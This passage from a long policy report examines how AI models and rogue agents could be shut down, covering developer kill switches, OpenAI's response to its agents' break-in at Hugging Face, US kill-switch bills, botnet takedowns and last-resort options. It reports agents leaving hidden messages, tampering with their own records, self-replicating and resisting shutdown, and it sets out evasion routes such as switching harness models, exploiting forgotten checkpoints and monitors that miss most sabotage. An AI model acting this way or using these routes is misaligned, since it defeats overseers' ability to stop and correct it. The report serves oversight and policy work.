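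Revoking credentials faster helps little if nobody knows they need to be revoked. OpenAI took nine days to link its agents to the break-in at Hugging Face, so revoking a credential in five minutes rather than a day would have made little difference. Revocation also works only at services that check credentials. An agent running an open-weight model on its own server would lose some accounts but keep running until someone shut down the server.

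## Shutting down a model that its developer still hosts

An AI agent stops working when the company that hosts its model stops answering its requests. Nobody has to find the agent's server or freeze its money first, so hosted models should be the easiest to shut down. In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew its two most advanced models from all customers at very short notice. OpenAI had more trouble in July, when it was still finding versions of the research model behind the Hugging Face intrusion ten days after the alert that exposed the problem.

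### What a developer can stop

*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) describes kill switches as systems that let an organisation rapidly shut down whatever it believes is contributing to a harmful event. At refineries and chemical plants, such systems halt a process when conditions become hazardous. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that the strongest AI systems cannot be shut down by unplugging one machine, because they run across many computers. "Shutting down" a model can mean at least five things.

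A developer can stop one agent by ending its run or refusing its requests, and so can a business that runs its own agents. Salesforce's MuleSoft sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that halts a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, and then blocks the credentials the agent needs. The company claims the halt stays in force even if the agent tries to evade it, but Axios cites no test of this.

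Suspending an account stops every agent that uses it, but an agent with a second account, perhaps a stolen one, can continue. Withdrawing a model from all users cuts off every account, but the developer's own staff may still be running the model. To prevent that, the developer has to isolate the weights by moving them to restricted storage and removing the other copies. It may also have to halt training, because agents can misbehave during training. For example, OpenAI's agents left their first messages for one another during training runs.

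| Act | Who can do it | What may keep running | How fast it went in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping one agent | The developer, or whoever runs the harness | Other agents on the same model | OpenAI began stopping runs five and a half hours after its July alert |
| Suspending an account | The developer, or a cloud company that resells the model | Agents on other accounts | An automatic limit slowed one stolen account after two minutes |
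| Withdrawing a model from all users | The developer, sometimes on a government's order | The developer's internal runs | Anthropic reportedly had less than 90 minutes |
| Isolating the weights | The developer | Any version it has overlooked | OpenAI took four days, and six more for a version it had missed |
| Halting training | The developer | Finished models | OpenAI took six days for the July model |

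### Ten days in July

OpenAI's first steps after the alert of 19 July were to remove 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disable 311 software repositories that they had used for messages. It did this in the early hours of 20 July and blocked all runs of ExploitGym the same day.

Stopping the model itself took longer. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down every job using that family of research models and locked the weights. Two days later OpenAI stopped all training and inference related to the model and others derived from it, which suggests that the earlier shutdown had not covered everything. On 29 July it found and shut down another checkpoint (a saved version of the weights) from the same family. That checkpoint had been receiving little traffic.

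A company produces many checkpoints while it trains a model, and somebody had apparently lost track of this one. Nothing suggests that an agent had hidden it. But an agent trying to survive could exploit this kind of gap, which lasted for six days after OpenAI believed it had finished. OpenAI needed a complete list of what was running and where, which a faster switch would not have provided.

OpenAI kept the weights but moved them to restricted storage, removed the copies that researchers had been using and began replacing the encryption keys. Keeping a dangerous model makes sense if investigators still need to study it, but somebody can restart it, so the shutdown lasts only as long as the company maintains the restrictions.

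The company also slowed its other work. In August, Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that OpenAI said it had paused training for two weeks. At the end of that month, OpenAI wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. According to Ortutay's *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026), the company paused training of its most advanced models again in late September, the day after it disclosed that its agents had interacted with US government websites in unexpected ways. Two days after that pause, it delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

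These pauses are decent evidence that OpenAI's leaders will stop expensive work when they are worried. We can't infer much from them about how quickly OpenAI could stop work in an emergency, because the leaders chose when to pause and had time to plan.

### Who has to act within 30 minutes

OpenAI's monitors should alert staff within 30 minutes. Staff then have another 30 minutes to show that a severe alert is false, or else they pause the run. They may also end the run immediately. OpenAI is also building a system that ends an evaluation when nobody responds to an alert, and it eventually aims to have "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues".

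The rule would probably have reversed the 27 June decision to let the ExploitGym run continue, if somebody had classed the alert as severe. On-call staff would have had to show that the alarm was false, which they could not have done because it was real. OpenAI is still writing the framework for rating the severity of each kind of behaviour.

Two half-hours add up to an hour, which is long enough for an agent to do damage. OpenAI's agents would still have read about 170 of its secrets in an hour at their average rate on 19 July. Air and colleagues' agents needed at most about an hour to copy themselves.

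Responders must be able to find the runs they want to stop. In August, OpenAI was still developing a tool to identify and halt evaluations across the company by type of job, agent or task. It also planned to specify who may pause a run, isolate a system or approve a restart. Both would have helped in July, when on-call staff had information that had not reached the people in charge.

Automatic shutdown also depends on monitoring that takes a lot of extra computing. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI's new monitors, which examine a model's activity at every token, add roughly 20% to the computing a training run needs. A run that used to take 100 days would take about 120 on the same chips. OpenAI now requires this monitoring for its most capable training runs.

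According to Axios, Anthropic puts more emphasis on whether its monitors can spot sabotage. The monitors can flag suspicious behaviour, stall risky actions and alert a person. In a reported test with Claude Opus 4.6, which used 40 specially designed attacks and ten trials, the monitors caught eight attacks every time, caught twelve in only some trials, and never caught the other 20. That puts the average detection rate between 23% and 47%, so an automatic shutdown triggered by those monitors would have missed most attempts of this kind.

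False alarms are the other difficulty. The first pass of Anthropic's transcript search flagged about one run in 52, and nearly all of those flags were false alarms. Researchers would soon want to turn off a system that stopped every flagged run. This is probably why Anthropic has limited automatic stops to narrow cases, such as the classifier that ends a hacking evaluation when an agent tries to escape.

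The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework covers models that might interfere with their operators' ability to direct, modify or shut them down. It addresses when stronger safeguards become necessary, but not how quickly staff must end a run.

METR's exercise inside Anthropic tested monitors, so it was not a shutdown drill either. A useful drill would start harmless runs on several clusters, including one from an old checkpoint nobody has used for weeks, and measure how long it takes to stop them all. OpenAI's July response gives a rough idea of how long this would take at one company, although OpenAI had to rebuild damaged systems at the same time.

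### The order of 12 June

The US government has forced a developer to withdraw a model. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. OraCore's *A 90-minute takedown turns AI ops into crisis* quotes a press report that the White House gave the company's executives less than 90 minutes.

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to Anthropic's account in Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The order applied to foreigners inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, as Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence* explains. But Anthropic had no reliable way to verify a user's nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. The department lifted the controls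 later in June, Roll Call reports, and both models were available again by 1 July.

So the company could withdraw a model quickly but not selectively. A developer that knew more about its customers could have kept serving Americans. This is a reason to check customers' identities that is separate from catching rogue agents. The same limitation would matter if an agent were using one of a million accounts and the developer could not tell which. The developer would have to either let the agent run or cut off a million customers.

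The case is much weaker evidence about whether anyone could stop an agent that resists. Neither model was trying to stay available. Anthropic cooperated, knew where its models were running and only had to close its customers' access. As Mondaq describes it, the order did not require the company to isolate the weights or end its American employees' internal runs. An agent trying to survive could have used the notice period to copy its harness elsewhere, start runs under other names or interfere with the staff carrying out the order. Models have already tried to copy themselves, hide their motives and disable an off switch, according to Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill*.

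The order's legal basis was also improvised. Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises the law professor Alan Rozenshtein's argument that the order showed the government has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent legal framework for using it. Export controls are an odd basis for an emergency shutdown, because they regulate who may have a technology. An order that bars foreigners from using a model would not stop an agent run by an American, or one that no human is running.

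### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), or H.R. 9917, would require large developers to keep the ability to shut down their models and would let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill in the U.S. House on 23 July.

A system falls under the bill if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at current American cloud prices. At November's median price of $3.92 an hour for an H100 chip, $100 million buys about 25.5 million hours, or 10,000 chips running for 106 days. At $2 an hour, the same chips would have to run for 208 days. The department would decide which price to use, and that choice could determine whether a model is covered.

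The company must also offer such a system to others and, counting its affiliates, have earned at least $500 million from AI in the previous calendar year. A company that trained a huge model only for its own use would be exempt. A company that makes most of its money from advertising might also be exempt, depending on how the department attributes revenue to AI.

Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model's inference, end users' access to it, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The department would also have to consider milder measures, such as slowing a model, disabling one of its capabilities or moving customers to an earlier version. Companies would have to report a covered incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it.

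Several kinds of event count as a covered incident:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut down
- unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
- a system concealing its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- loss of control, which includes a system gaining unauthorised access to its own weights

The last of these is the most useful against self-exfiltration, because an agent has to reach its weights before it can copy them. In principle, the department could intervene after the agent reaches the weights but before it copies them.

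The department could issue an order only after a finding that a covered incident had occurred, so it could not act on a forecast. It would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, and the order would have to be proportionate. The company would then have to preserve the weights and records, notify users as far as practicable and confirm that it had complied. The department would then check. Ignoring an order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million. The bill covers companies with revenue of at least $500 million, which equals 25 days of the higher penalty.

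H.R. 9917 doesn't let the department halt training, which is a serious omission because OpenAI's agents first reached the internet without permission during training experiments. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's training, internal use or release before any harm occurred, if the model posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in property damage. PolicyRisk's *FRONTIER Act* describes these thresholds, which are much higher than those in H.R. 9917.

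### Kennedy's button

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, has proposed a simpler measure, the AI Emergency Button Act, which would require anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States to build in a kill switch. The company would decide when to use it. On 16 September, Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a fast route that a single senator can block. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected (Anews, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026).

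Paul wanted a bipartisan committee to study the risks first. Kennedy refused because he thought another study would delay action. Despite the objection, the Senate can still take up the bill by other procedures (Sabah, *ABD Senatosunda, "yapay zeka acil kapatma tuşu" yasa tasarısı talebi reddedildi*). But Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, judged the same day that Congress had essentially run out of time to act on AI before the midterm elections.

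| | AI Kill Switch Act | AI Emergency Button Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could order a shutdown | Homeland Security | The company itself | The Commerce Secretary |
| When | After a covered incident | When the company decides | When a catastrophic risk is imminent |
| Duty to keep a working switch | Yes | Yes | Not explicitly |
| Progress | Introduced in the House on 23 July | Fast-track request blocked on 16 September | Introduced in the House |

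None of the three appears to have become law by early December, and all will lapse in early January unless Congress acts.

### Whether the July intrusion would have counted

Lieu told CNBC in August that Congress needed to pass his bill this year because advanced closed models were already hacking other companies (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). But the bill might not have covered the best-known case, the break-in at Hugging Face, because the agents responsible were taking a structured test. The bill covers only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and its definition of loss of control repeats the exclusion.

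The government could argue that the test ended when the agents left the test environment. The bill requires red-teaming (testing by simulated attack) to take place in a controlled environment, and an environment is hardly controlled if agents reach another company's servers from it. But the bill does not define "other structured testing". A company facing a shutdown order would certainly argue that ExploitGym qualified, and a court might agree.

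The bill fits the less serious events of May better, because some of those agents were in training runs, which are not tests. If OpenAI became aware of a covered incident when an internal team saw disallowed internet access around 26 May, it would have had to report it by about 10 June, a month before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI could argue that a few employees' observations did not make the company aware of a loss of control.

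Keeping the model internal would probably not have exempted OpenAI. The company sells access to other large models, which would make it a covered company, and the definition of covered technology doesn't require the particular model to be on sale. The model would still have had to meet the $100 million test for development cost.

The drafters can't have had the intrusion in mind, because the text on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, the day Hugging Face cut off the agents and eight days before OpenAI disclosed its role. The testing exclusion is too broad, though it makes sense to have one, because a researcher who deliberately provokes a model into resisting shutdown should not trigger an emergency order. The department could not narrow the exclusion by regulation, since the bill lets it update which companies and technologies are covered but not which incidents.

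### California and Europe

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, already has narrower wording. It requires developers to report certain incidents in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, and excludes only evaluations designed to elicit that behaviour. Because ExploitGym tests hacking rather than deception, the law might have covered agents that tampered with their transcripts if they had also materially increased catastrophic risk. Developers have 15 days to report, as in H.R. 9917, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

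California's SB 53 does not require a shutdown mechanism. SB 1047, which the state legislature passed in 2024, would have barred developers of the largest models from starting training until they could "promptly enact a full shutdown." The shutdown had to cover training and the use of any copies under the developer's control. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, partly because it regulated models by their size and cost rather than by how risky their uses were. The same criticism would apply to H.R. 9917, which, unlike SB 1047, would not cover training.

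New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, likewise focuses on safety plans and on incident reports, which are due within 72 hours. These laws could help officials learn that something is wrong, but they leave the decision to stop a model to its developer.

Under the EU's AI Act as adopted in 2024, the European Commission can, from August 2026, require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it from the European market. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Like the American order of June, this power mainly covers what customers can use, so it would suit a dangerous product better than a research model running inside a laboratory in California.

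The AI Act also requires high-risk systems, such as some of those used in hiring or critical infrastructure, to have a "stop" button or similar procedure for the people overseeing them. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing many of the requirements for high-risk systems from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. A stop button for a hiring tool would do little to stop an agent that calls the underlying model from somewhere else.

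Britain could use its Export Control Act of 2002 to restrict transfers of AI abroad, according to Mondaq, but the act does not mention AI and its main purpose is to keep sensitive technology from leaving the country. A member of Parliament has proposed amending pending legislation to address AI escaping human control.

### Who should decide

Kennedy's bill leaves the shutdown decision to the developer, which knows the system best and can act fastest but loses money whenever it stops a model. Relying on a company's judgment alone seems unwise after OpenAI's decision of 27 June.

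Officials have less to lose commercially than the company, but they would usually depend on it to tell them about an incident. ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, says in *An AI 'Kill Switch'* that governments have no infrastructure for shutting down several companies' models at once. It also says that a developer who notices a problem in a competitor's system could need hours or days to reach someone able to stop it. The July attack supports the second claim, since Hugging Face could not tell at first whose agents had attacked it.

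A government could also abuse the power to order a shutdown, for example to punish a company it disliked. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, warns that it is still unclear who would order a shutdown, what would be shut down and when that would be justified. H.R. 9917 addresses some of these questions by requiring a finding, a proportionate response and a report to Congress, and by allowing challenges in the federal appeals court in Washington.

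The bill's protections are weaker once an order is in place. A company has 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, and the department has five days to answer. If it doesn't answer, the request is denied. The model stays off in the meantime, so even a mistaken order could last a week before the company got a decision. The bill also sets no date on which an order expires. The FRONTIER Act is better on this point because it would limit provisional orders to 45 days and final orders to 90 days, which the Commerce Secretary could renew only on a new finding.

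### Customers who depend on the model

Withdrawing a popular model harms people who have done nothing wrong. According to Mondaq, the June order cut off British users without warning. After Lieu and Moran introduced their bill, TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raised similar concerns about whether businesses could keep operating if the government switched off a model they relied on.

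Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. Under H.R. 9917 most would not, because the cost and revenue tests exclude small developers. But their software might stop working if it relied on a model that the government had ordered shut down. The bill requires the department to consider the risk to critical infrastructure. It also allows customers to be moved to an earlier version of the model, which would keep many of them from losing service.

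The more people depend on a model, the more reluctant its developer or a government will be to turn it off on uncertain evidence, which also reduces safety. Milder measures help because staff can justify suspending one account or slowing a model down much sooner than a global shutdown.

A mandatory switch could also become a target. Whoever gained control of it could cause an outage at hospitals and banks, so a developer would have to guard it at least as carefully as the model. *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, argues that the switch would itself bring about a catastrophe. That seems exaggerated for hosted models, since developers can already cut off their customers and H.R. 9917 would mostly require them to keep that ability.

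### A harness that switches models

Turning off a model may not stop the agent that was using it. The agent's instructions, memory, passwords and unfinished work are usually stored in its harness, which can run on a computer the developer doesn't control. When the developer withdraws the model, the harness receives an error. If the harness is set up with a backup model, it can send that model the same instructions and records, and the agent can continue.

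Many honest businesses want their software to work this way. A company that lost access to Fable 5 on 12 June would have benefited from having another supplier ready, and H.R. 9917 lists moving dependent operations to a backup system as a measure for the department to consider. These arrangements would also protect a rogue agent built on the same software from a shutdown.

The replacement model might refuse to continue, misunderstand the notes it received or lack the skill for a difficult step. In Air and colleagues' experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 produced working copies about ten times as often as the open-weight model it installed. An agent that switched from the better model to the weaker one would lose much of its ability to replicate, which is a good reason to cut off the strongest model quickly even when the agent has others available. But the benefit of doing so shrinks as weaker models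 improve, and a harness that only has to keep a server running and pay its bills might not need the strongest model.

H.R. 9917 might let the government order a large developer to stop a harness the developer runs itself, because the bill's definition of an AI system includes software that uses AI to operate autonomously. It would not give the government that power over a harness on most customers' servers, because those customers would not meet the bill's revenue test. Revoking the agent's credentials, as Salesforce's product does, would work whichever model the agent was using, but only at services that check those credentials.

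When a developer cuts off an agent, it could warn other developers and send them the agent's instructions or other distinctive signs so that they can refuse it too. Speed would matter, because the software that runs the agent can switch models in seconds. Even a fast warning would reach only companies that host models, so it would not help if the software were calling an open-weight model on a machine that none of them can monitor.

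## Stopping copies that run on other people's machines

A developer can switch off a hosted model because it runs on the developer's own servers. A copy on someone else's GPUs runs without contacting the developer, so whoever wants to stop it has to find the machine and get its owner to act. The nearest precedent is the effort to shut down botnets, networks of hijacked computers that criminals control remotely. Police and software companies have disabled most of a botnet's servers within days, but some botnets survived or came back. Nobody appears to have published a drill in which defenders tried to shut down copies of an AI model in this way.

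### Why nobody can recall open weights

An ordinary program can run a model's weights without the developer's permission. Anthony Aguirre runs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of new technologies. In Gulf News' *Experts warn rogue-like AI bots could target critical global infrastructure*, he says that once an agent has moved to outside hardware, "they can't unplug you," because either the agent pays for the service itself or the people paying don't know it is there.

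When a model's weights are stolen, there may at first be only a few copies to find, but thousands of people may legitimately hold the weights of an open model. The open model's developer can delete its download page and ask other sites to do the same, which would inconvenience an agent that planned to fetch a fresh copy. But the developer can't delete the files people already have, many of which are compressed or retrained versions that no longer match the original's fingerprint.

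An open-weight model is harder to recall than a faulty car because nobody keeps a register of who has a copy, and most of those people have no reason to give it up. A law against possessing a particular model would probably work on large companies, but an agent already running the model could ignore it.

### Who could act instead

| Who | What they could do | What would hold them up |
|---|---|---|
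| Cloud provider | Close the account and wipe the machine | It has to know which customer to cut off |
| Network operator | Block traffic to and from the machine | The copy keeps running, and may reconnect from another address |
| Police | Seize servers and trace payments | They need legal grounds, and authority where the machine is |
| Court | Order a host, a domain registrar or a payment company to act | Someone has to bring a case and identify the machine or account |
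| Foreign government | Use any of these powers on its own territory | It may disagree about the danger, or refuse to help |

The cloud provider can act fastest, since it owns the hardware and its contract usually lets it suspend a customer. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, told USA Today that stopping an AI system in a single building could be "trivially easy", because someone could pull a plug or block its internet access. But the provider may hesitate, because shutting off a data centre also stops everybody else's work there. Vermeer points out that if the people in charge of a switch aren't liable for failing to use it, it may never be rational for them to use it.

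If an agent paid its bills and had not attacked anyone, the police might not have grounds for a warrant unless it had opened its account with false documents or paid with stolen money. If the machine were abroad, they would also need another country's help. In Gulf News, John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, describes defenders shutting a model down in one place, only for it to reappear in Russia, where they can't reach it.

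### Emotet and TrickBot

Emotet spread through email attachments, and its operators sold other criminals access to the computers it infected. In January 2021, police from eight countries, coordinated by Europol, took over several hundred of its servers. The takeover followed about two years of mapping the network. The US Justice Department estimated that Emotet had infected about 1.6 million computers in roughly the nine months before the takeover. The police used Emotet's own update system to send infected machines a file that removed the malware on 25 April.

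Emotet returned in November 2021, ten months after the takeover. By March 2022, the network company Lumen had counted about 130,000 newly infected machines, roughly 8% of the earlier total. The percentage is only a rough guide because the two counts come from different organisations. Still, the takeover clearly did lasting damage, even though Emotet came back.

The criminals rebuilt Emotet partly through TrickBot, a botnet that had survived its own takedown. TrickBot had infected more than a million devices since 2016. In October 2020, Microsoft obtained a US court order against its servers and worked with telecommunications companies in several countries to disable them. Microsoft first identified 69 servers, and the operators tried to add 59 more. Within about a week, Microsoft and its partners had disabled 120 of the 128, but the remaining eight were enough for the operators to keep TrickBot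 running.

Copies of an AI agent could recover in a similar way. If defenders remove 94% of 1,000 copies, 60 remain. If those can keep doubling, they will number about 1,000 again after four doublings (60 × 2⁴ = 960). Removing 99% leaves ten copies, which need between six and seven doublings. Removing more copies therefore delays the recovery, but the length of the delay depends on how quickly the survivors can find new machines.

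### Where the comparison fails

Finding new machines is much harder for a large model than for a botnet. The Emotet botnet could run unnoticed on almost any office computer, and its operators didn't pay for the hardware or the electricity. A trillion-parameter model needs sixteen H100s, which rent for about $45,000 a month, so 1,000 copies would cost about $45 million a month. In *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026), Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security specialists, calls this dependence on models and compute "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet".

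Hardware limits small models much less. Renting the chips to run a thousand copies of a model that fits on one gaming chip would cost about $518,000 a month, and an agent that hijacked the chips would pay nothing. A group of agents also doesn't need a model on every machine. A few copies on powerful servers could direct ordinary malware on many cheap devices, so the scarcity of GPUs would limit the number of copies but not the number of hijacked devices. Defenders would then have a few valuable servers to look for, much as they did with Emotet.

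Other differences favour the agent. The police could remove Emotet through its update system because infected machines accepted commands from whoever controlled the servers. Independent copies of an AI agent need not take commands from a central server, so defenders might have to deal with each one separately. There might also be no human operator to arrest. The owner of an infected office computer usually wants the malware gone, whereas a cloud company may see a copy of an AI agent as a good customer.

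TrickBot's operators needed days to bring in replacement servers. An agent could start looking for another host as soon as it lost one, at any hour. So defenders would probably need to find most of the copies and then act against them all at once, as the police did with Emotet. That takes preparation, but two years of mapping would be far too slow.

### Amodei's forecast

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that in 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents could be capable of "taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet" (a network of hijacked machines). He thinks this might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and gives this risk as a reason for companies to slow the improvement of their models.

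His main evidence is how agents cooperated in the attack on Hugging Face. He argues that a more capable swarm with the same motives could have been catastrophic. He also says AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mostly because AI systems now help build their successors.

The attack on Hugging Face is good evidence that agents can cooperate in doing harm, but much weaker evidence about the size of a future botnet, because the agents ran on OpenAI's hardware throughout and OpenAI had switched off their safety filters. Amodei's forecast depends on agents getting past those limits, and he gives few details of how they would.

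Rahul Madduluri, a co-founder of the security company Doppel, told Sabin that persistent swarms could cause many billions of dollars in damage today, since they would only need to compromise a few widely used software providers. His point about shared software has some support: in 2024, a faulty update from one security company grounded flights and disrupted hospitals worldwide. Researchers at another company, Calif, used AI models to help build a worm that could take over WeChat accounts and spread to the owner's contacts without anyone clicking on anything. People directed that work, but it shows how far an attack might spread through a single flaw in a popular app.

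Sceptics mostly argue from how the internet works. In CBS News' *Could AI really take over the internet?*, Vishal Misra of Columbia University notes that traffic passes through millions of routers from different manufacturers, running different operating systems, so an attacker has no single system to compromise. This is a strong argument that a worm relying on one flaw could not take over the internet, but it is weaker for agents that can look for a new flaw in each system. Those agents would still need time and computing power for every kind of machine they attacked.

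Thickstun thinks the need for computing power would stop rogue copies. He told Gulf News that today's smartest models need massive data centres to run, and that fears of a takeover would be more realistic if there were evidence that such models could replicate on other systems. Both points are weaker for open-weight models, because some have already copied themselves in experiments and two servers can hold even a very large one. But millions of copies would still need far more GPUs than an agent could easily steal or rent.

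Misra and Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security company SentinelOne who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, also blame the July attack on poor security at OpenAI. But better security at OpenAI would not protect against an agent running on open weights elsewhere.

The case against a takeover of the entire internet by September 2027 looks stronger than the case for it, but neither side has tested its position. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, told CBS News that an attack could be a disaster without covering the whole internet. Jack Nelson, head of security at the software company Ivanti, told Sabin that thousands of agents making "good enough" decisions at machine speed could cause serious disruption.

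### Three last resorts

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three last-resort measures that the United States might be able to take quickly and alone if copies had already spread around the world. Vermeer assumes an AI that poses an imminent, catastrophic threat and can survive without human maintenance. Nothing agents have done so far comes close to this. For smaller emergencies, he thinks local measures, such as cutting power to a group of data centres, would probably be better.

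#### Sending another AI after it

One option is to release specialised AI tools against the rogue AI, and Vermeer describes two kinds. "Digital vermin" would spread from machine to machine and use up computing power so that the rogue AI couldn't use it. A "hunter/killer" AI would find and delete the rogue AI's copies.

Hunter/killers and vermin would both have to break into computers and establish themselves there, and the vermin would also have to adapt faster than the rogue AI could remove them. A hunter/killer might have one large advantage, because its makers could give it whole data centres while the rogue AI had to find resources wherever it could. But it might need so much independence to win that its makers would lose control of it too. A kill switch would help with that, but the rogue AI might find and use it.

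Vermeer considers these tools more likely to work than the other two options, and less destructive. He also calls them highly speculative and reports no tests of either.

#### Shutting down the internet

Turning off the internet would make it harder for copies to spread and coordinate. Vermeer considers three ways to do it.

The networks that make up the internet constantly exchange information about which routes lead where. If all the largest network operators withdrew their routes at once, almost everything on the internet would become unreachable. But to force this, the United States would have to control nearly all of those operators, and most are probably based abroad.

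The domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses, looks like an easier target. Twelve organisations, nine of them headquartered in the United States, run its 13 root servers. If all the root servers went down, stored copies of their records would keep many names working for a while, but most lookups would probably fail after about a day. This would badly affect people, since few know any numerical addresses, but a capable AI could store the ones it needed. Shutting down the servers might therefore do more harm to the defenders than to the AI.

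Physically disconnecting the internet would be even harder. There are more than 1,000 exchange points where networks meet and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables, as well as satellites and private links. Vermeer estimates that disabling the 10 to 20 biggest exchange points and some key groups of cables would disrupt a large majority of traffic. It would still leave many routes open.

An internet shutdown would also interrupt financial systems, public safety services, industrial controls and military functions. It would not remove any copies, so people would still have to find and delete them without using the internet.

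#### Nuclear explosions in space

The most extreme option is a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse. A nuclear warhead exploding above the atmosphere produces a pulse that can induce damaging voltages in electronics on the ground. At the benchmark peak strength of 50,000 volts per metre, a one-centimetre conductor would pick up 500 volts, which could destroy small components.

Buildings would weaken the pulse. A windowless building with metal siding cuts the field inside to a tenth, leaving 50 volts in the same conductor, and large data centres may have similar protection. Vermeer thinks the only way to find out how much equipment would fail is to set off a real pulse.

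The number of warheads needed is another obstacle. Each explosion would produce a field of more than 75% of peak strength over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering a tenth of the world's land, or 15 million square kilometres, would take about 150 explosions. The US would also have to space them out, because the atmosphere needs time to recover between pulses.

The collateral damage could outweigh the benefit. The pulses might cripple power grids and communications that people needed to survive and to keep fighting the AI. The AI, meanwhile, could recover from backups or act through shielded robots. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear attack and respond with their own nuclear weapons. Vermeer concludes that the pulse may not be a viable option, and that no existing tool is likely to be reliable against an AI that has spread worldwide.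 He therefore emphasizes prevention and coordination before a crisis.

### Plans for an emergency

Planners first have to decide what counts as an emergency. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), another RAND report, found no clear threshold for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. It also found that companies' safety frameworks differed on how to escalate a problem. The report recommends that governments and developers agree on a definition and detection criteria, that governments track computing resources, and that developers hold regular exercises. It warns that containment may fail if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it.

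*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) proposes a warning scale based on a method that intelligence agencies use to watch for threats. The Institute for Security and Technology, the think tank that employs the three, lists seven behaviours to monitor, including deception, self-preservation and acquiring resources without permission.

| Level | What observers have seen |
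|---|---|
| 0 | None of the seven behaviours |
| 1 | The behaviours appear only in research or controlled evaluations |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several studies finding the same behaviour |
| 3 | Several real incidents with a consistent pattern |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, several behaviours in one case, deliberate concealment, or measurable harm |
| 5 | Controls have failed, corrections don't work, and there is large-scale harm |

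The attack on Hugging Face is hard to place on this scale. It began in an evaluation, which suggests level 1, but the agents broke into a real company, used resources without permission and tampered with some of their own records, which looks more like level 4. A government using the scale would need a rule for tests that affect outsiders, since OpenAI's and Anthropic's best-known incidents of 2026 all began in tests.

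*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, May 2026) proposes different responses for an AI that deliberately resists control and for an accident, such as many automated systems interacting too fast for people to intervene. For accidents, it recommends circuit breakers, which stop a system automatically, much as stock exchanges halt trading during a crash. For a hostile AI, it recommends measures that officials authorise and escalate step by step, because the AI may adapt to whatever they do.

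| Severity class | Against a hostile AI | After an accident |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems, using another AI against it | Automatic kill switches, sandboxes, human checkpoints |
| 1 | Cutting off networks and computing power, with international help | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, splitting up national networks |
| 2 | Shutting down power and production, despite catastrophic damage | Shutdowns across many countries |

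A handful of copies on rented servers would presumably belong in class 0. Gruetzemacher's most useful point for that situation is that containment isn't enough, because a dormant copy can start spreading again if officials restore power or reconnect a network before removing every copy. Emotet's return through machines infected with other malware was a milder version of the same problem.

Gruetzemacher also argues that better backups would make a response more likely, because officials will be readier to order a shutdown if they know that hospitals and food supplies can cope with it. The framework is a proposal, and its measures against a hostile AI are untested.

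A minister's written answer to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence* (Jarvis, 2026), confirms that the British government's AI risk register includes loss-of-control scenarios. Burges Salmon's *Preparing for AI emergencies* summarises a proposal by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, to give the government emergency powers to obtain information from AI companies, direct their actions and restrict access to models. Those powers would help with hosted models, but if an agent had rented a server abroad, there might be no AI company for the government to direct.

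### Exercises so far

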